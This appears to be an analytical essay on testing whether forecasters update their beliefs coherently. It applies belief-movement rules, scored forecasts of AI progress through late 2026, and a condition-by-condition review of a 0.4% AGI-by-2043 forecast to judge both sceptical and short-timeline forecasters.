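A forecaster's own record allows another check. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives the final version of the rule linking changes in belief to falls in uncertainty. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability P, the squared changes in their forecast will add up, on average, to P(1 − P) by the time the question is settled.

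Suppose an outcome needs three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, and the answers come one at a time. The forecast starts at 12.5%.

| What happens | Chance | Forecast | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first condition fails | 50% | 12.5%, 0% | 0.016 |
| The second fails | 25% | 12.5%, 25%, 0% | 0.078 |
| The third fails | 12.5% | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.328 |
| All three hold | 12.5% | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.328 |

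The probability-weighted average of the totals is 0.109, which is 0.125 × 0.875. Individual totals differ by a factor of twenty, so the rule is little help in predicting the total for any single run.

The rule also misses one kind of stubbornness. Someone who ignored the first two answers and stayed at 12.5% until the end would also average 0.109, because the final jump would be larger. The rule detects forecasters whose numbers are wrong on average, such as one who creeps up to 20% when the evidence supports 50%. Detecting someone who ignores answers requires the P/q check, which compares each change with the answer that prompted it.

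For a forecast of 0.4%, the expected total movement is about 0.004, and nearly all of it comes from the one case in 250 where the milestone arrives and the forecast climbs to 100%. In the other 249 cases, a coherent forecast may fade to zero with a total movement of about 0.00002. A sceptic who would have responded to good news therefore usually leaves the same record as one who never would have. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only for collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which takes about a dozen settled questions that started at 50%, or about 750 that started at 0.4%.

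A forecast of 50% can look just as unresponsive. A commenter on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years. That person's forecast typically moves by about a tenth of a percentage point a week. Over the ten years, the expected number of weeks with a move above one point is a half, because a move that large would happen only if the catastrophe occurred.

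A record of dates is even less informative. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from someone who updates coherently, because we can't tell from the sequence how wide a range of outcomes that person considers possible. Timeline forecasters who want others to check their updating should therefore publish probabilities for fixed years as well as a headline date.

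A forecaster's record on other questions helps too. In the data on geopolitical forecasts, people who changed their minds unusually often on one question tended to do so on others, so a forecaster's habits show up on questions that settle quickly. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis suggests checking whether events that someone calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, for both first forecasts and later revisions. If the revisions are more underconfident than the first forecasts, the person is updating too slowly.

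### Who underestimated recent progress

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now resolved to allow a rough check of this kind. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts, including Todd's own, against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
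| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

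Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI specialists were somewhat closer. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that solving hard problems with known answers was a long way from having new ideas.

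Todd attributes the missed forecasts to two mistakes. First, after progress sped up in 2024, Todd hedged by forecasting a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Second, Todd treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, but on the curve that scores tend to follow, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made these mistakes would have made them on every benchmark, so the misses are not independent evidence of general pessimism.

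Company leaders come out best in this scoring, with only slightly optimistic forecasts, because what they promised within six months happened in six to eighteen. But eighteen months is three times as long as they forecast, and the same ratio would turn a three-year forecast of AGI into nine years. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and progress accelerated during the period, which favours anyone who expected it to be fast.

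The prediction in the last row of the table, that models would quickly master benchmarks with little effect on the economy, could have failed but has held so far. A sceptic who made it in 2024 has a progressive protective belt in Lakatos's sense, whereas one who predicted that the models themselves would stall, and turned to the economic argument only after they didn't, is using it to retreat from a failed prediction.

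### The ten conditions in late 2026

With three and a half years gone, the forecast for 2043 can face the same tests. None of its ten conditions is fully settled.

| Condition | Estimate in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Open, with no agreed sign of success |
| Learning faster than people | 40% | Met where a computer can check the work, open elsewhere |
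| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Met for many software tasks, but there is no AGI to price |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Open |
| Massive expansion of chips and power | 46% | Open, with fast growth so far |
| No derailment (five conditions) | 38% combined | Cannot be met before 2043, and none has failed |

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their estimate for algorithms with four tasks that looked far easier than AGI but had resisted years of work: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. They also said they wouldn't be surprised by commercial self-driving cars or breakthroughs in medical imaging within the decade, so even success on those tasks would have given them little evidence. The surprises came in mathematics and programming. They had also cited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected their own work to be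 automated later than all other human tasks, and took this as evidence against self-improving AI. The survey result on Millennium problems is a reason to give such expectations less weight.

The 60% estimate should rise, but the condition requires AI that takes on new kinds of work without giant task-specific datasets or billions of dollars of task-specific engineering. The programming gains don't meet it because, as Wiblin notes, the companies made coding agents their top priority and trained for them intensively.

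The fast-learning condition has moved further. People learn slowly, one attempt at a time, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed three ways to get round this: realistic simulations, enormous recordings of people at work, and many copies practising in parallel while updating one shared model. Developers now do something close to the third for programming and mathematics, where a computer can score thousands of attempts automatically. Elsewhere the results are mixed. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, Wiblin reports that graders prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders are AI systems. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of messy office work, the same model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

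Running costs matter most, because that step had the lowest estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that an AI using as much computation as their estimate for a human brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. At the chip prices they assumed, $25 bought an hour of computing at about 10^16 operations a second, between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the brain figure. They doubted there was more than a 20% chance that AGI would need a thousandth of a brain's computation or less. Yet Redwood Research found, in an analysis Wiblin describes, that AI completes METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, or $3 for each hour of work by an engineer paid $100 an hour. That share has not grown as the tasks have become longer. On those tasks, AI uses far less computation than the brain estimate suggested.

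That evidence has limits. It comes from one benchmark, and the tasks that AI can't yet do may need much more computation. METR's rule of thumb is that when models succeed on half of a set of tasks, they always complete about a third of them and never complete another third. The gain came from software, the part of the estimate about which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were least certain, rather than from cheaper hardware. The price of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, roughly as the 2023 forecast assumed, but Wiblin notes that rent for one widely used chip has risen by 50% since December 2025.

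If AGI were cheaper to run, the chips condition would be easier to meet too. They thought production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Wiblin estimates that available AI compute is growing about threefold a year and that the industry will invest perhaps $600 billion in data centres in 2026. But the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, and AI companies can't keep taking capacity from phones and games for long. There has been less news about robots. Erdil expects them to manage simple chores in 2027, which is well short of cheap, capable robots at scale.

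Any of the five derailment conditions can fail early, but none can be confirmed until the deadline passes. If the risk stays constant, three and a half years without a derailment raise the probability that all five hold from 38% to 45%. Regulation looks more likely than it did, as the 2023 forecast predicted it would once AGI seemed close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all said they want the ability to carry out a coordinated pause.

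A reader who is cautious about this evidence might raise algorithms to 65%, fast learning to 45% and running costs to 30%, which gives a forecast of 1.1%. A more impressed reader might choose 80%, 60% and 60%, which gives 3.6%. Both are still below the 10% given by the contest's most sceptical panelist, so the evidence doesn't refute a low forecast. But it does make an unchanged 0.4% hard to defend, because anyone who still holds that forecast must have lowered other conditions by a combined factor of three to nine. The published figure dates from June 2023, and the points Sanders conceded to readers that year, about war and events that could speed up AI, would also raise it.

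### The same tests on short timelines

A long list of possible routes keeps a high forecast high, much as a long list of conditions keeps a low one low. Suppose that four drivers of progress each have an independent 50% chance of carrying AI to a milestone alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, and the forecast should fall to 88% after one driver fails, 75% after two, and 50% after three. In general, when a driver with chance r fails, the probability that the milestone does *not* arrive, 1 − P, should be divided by 1 − r, which mirrors the P/q rule. If a forecaster replaces every failed driver with a new one at 50%, the forecast stays at 94% however many drivers fail.

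Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, makes this kind of argument. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but holds that a steeper successor always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. No single plateau could count against that claim. His predicted date could still turn out to be wrong, as the historian Henry Adams's did. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

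Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's best-known critic, also has a core claim that can survive failed predictions. He holds that every competitive process eventually levels off, and he once fitted a curve that had internet use settling at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%. Kurzweil replies that the two disagree only about when the curves will flatten. Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes rest more on beliefs about history than on technical evidence. That is fair for arguments on the scale of a century, but less so for near-term forecasts that specify what will drive progress.

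Todd's forecast is of that kind. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models work longer on a problem, and building software that lets them act as agents. Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. If one stalls, readers can check whether Todd's probability falls.

Patel's newer forecast, which relies on automated researchers to supply the abilities that models lack, could also be proved wrong. As evidence that such researchers could do this, Patel reports that public training datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. Patel predicts that generally capable systems will arrive within a year of something like GPT-7 or GPT-8. If AI still can't do a video editor's job a year after those models,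 this route will have failed, and any new route would need its own evidence before it could support the same date.

Sudden good news calls for the same discipline. Claude Mythos appeared to bring six months of progress in three, but over the next two months progress returned to its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin attributed the jump to the model's unusual size and predicted similar jumps whenever a company trains a new largest model, with the old trend in between. An enthusiast could instead have called the jump the start of self-improvement and the slowdown a pause. Wiblin also said in advance that a faster pace at Anthropic's next release would be a big deal. METR's November estimate is evidence of that kind, and it counts for more because Wiblin had not already explained it away.

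A forecast date that keeps slipping deserves suspicion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023, and judged 27 too optimistic and the other four still undecided. Tesla's chief executive appears repeatedly, always with a date no more than two years away. Expecting the same wait year after year can be coherent, because the expected wait doesn't shrink if the chance of success stays constant over time. But if the average wait were two years, seven years would pass without success only about 3% of the time, so a forecaster should have lengthened the estimate long before then. Sceptics selected these predictions, and AI has since beaten many forecasts, but the same test works on any AGI date that stays the same distance away.

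### New obstacles and new routes

A sceptic who names a new obstacle when an old one clears may only be describing how bottlenecks behave. By Amdahl's law, once AI has taken over programming, the remaining work limits overall speed. Wiblin reports an AI researcher's remark that some jobs that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, yet progress over that decade stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without a matching jump in speed. Wiblin expects from such cases that compute would become a tighter limit if a company automated its whole staff. Sceptics were making this argument years before programming was automated, so they didn't invent it afterwards as an excuse.

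Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the best defence of naming new routes, even though they made the 0.4% forecast. They compare developing a technology to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. Only one path has to get through, so an expert who has seen many blocked paths can't conclude that all of them are blocked. They add that a promising path doesn't guarantee success within twenty years. Developers also move money and staff towards whatever works, so new drivers of progress naturally appear as old ones fade.

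Both defences depend on whether the forecaster left room for surprises. Suppose a sceptic thinks the listed conditions have a 40% chance of all holding and that there is a 75% chance nothing unlisted gets in the way, which gives a forecast of 30%. If the sceptic then discovers a new obstacle with an 80% chance of clearing, the chance that nothing *else* gets in the way rises to 75/80, or about 94%, and the forecast stays at 30%. If a listed condition with a 50% chance also turns out well, the forecast should double to 60%. The new obstacle is no reason to stay at 30%, because the original forecast already allowed for it.

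The same accounting applies in reverse to an optimist. If the optimist's listed routes have a 60% chance of success between them, and unlisted routes have a 25% chance, the forecast is 70%. If a listed route that had a 50% chance then fails, the forecast should drop to 40%. Finding a replacement among the unlisted routes restores the forecast only if the replacement looks better than the optimist had assumed.

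Few forecasters publish a numerical allowance for obstacles that nobody has named, but a wide distribution can have the same effect. Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder has a tail that reaches 2070, which leaves a lot of room for such obstacles.
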